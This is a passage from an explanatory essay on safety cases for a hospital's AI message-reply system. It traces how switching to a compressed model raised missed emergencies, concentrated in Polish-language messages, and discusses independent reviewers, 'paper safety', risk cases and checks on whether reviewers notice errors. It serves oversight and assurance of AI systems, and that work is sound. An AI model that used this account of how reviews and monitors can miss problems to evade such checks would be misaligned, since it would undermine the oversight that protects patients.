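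But the hospital tested the filter with reply model 2.4 and has since switched to 2.5, the compressed version. The filter hasn't changed and its own score is still valid, so monitoring the filter alone wouldn't reveal a problem. The reviewer needs to rerun only the 115 messages that the filter missed. Model 2.5 misses 18 of them, which is about 0.8% of the full set, with a confidence interval that extends to about 1.2%. The evidence no longer supports the claim, and the expected number of missed emergencies has risen from about 14 a year to 29.

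The reviewer then examines the assumption that the stored messages resemble real ones. The manager of patient services is responsible for checking which languages patients use, and last did so on 1 September, before the new clinic opened. The reviewer therefore reads the 18 missed messages and finds that all of them are in Polish. The set contains only 46 Polish emergencies, so the system misses about 39% of them. No one could claim that the assistant is safe for Polish-speaking patients at that rate, even if it missed well under 1% of emergencies overall.

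Restoring model 2.4 would halve the number of misses but might still leave Polish-speaking patients at much greater risk than others. Until the firm fixes the model, the hospital could send every message in Polish straight to a nurse. Few messages are in Polish, so it would be hard to argue that the extra work is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The reviewer shouldn't report to the person who wants the release. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independent verification for more critical components, up to verification by a separate organisation. A small hospital could exchange reviewers with another hospital.

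### Paperwork and decisions already made

Safety engineers call a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a product "paper safety". Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a reasonable defence, but a busy team can still produce 34 documents that nobody reads. The hospital could start with its table of four claims and write more only where a reviewer can't follow the reasoning. Automation doesn't remove the problem, because staff can approve a row of green ticks without thinking, just as they can a long report.

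A safety case may also defend a decision that managers have already made. The people who write it often want the product released, so they may look harder for support than for problems. One proposed remedy is a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, although the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A reviewer can look for evidence that would defeat the safety case without writing a second document.

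The hospital can make a bad decision harder to defend by setting each claim, its limit and its test before anyone sees the results. It should keep failed tests in the file, give the reviewer the power to delay a release, and record every decision that a review changes. If reviews change no decisions for a year, the hospital can put an outdated version number in a practice copy of the safety case and see whether the next reviewer notices.
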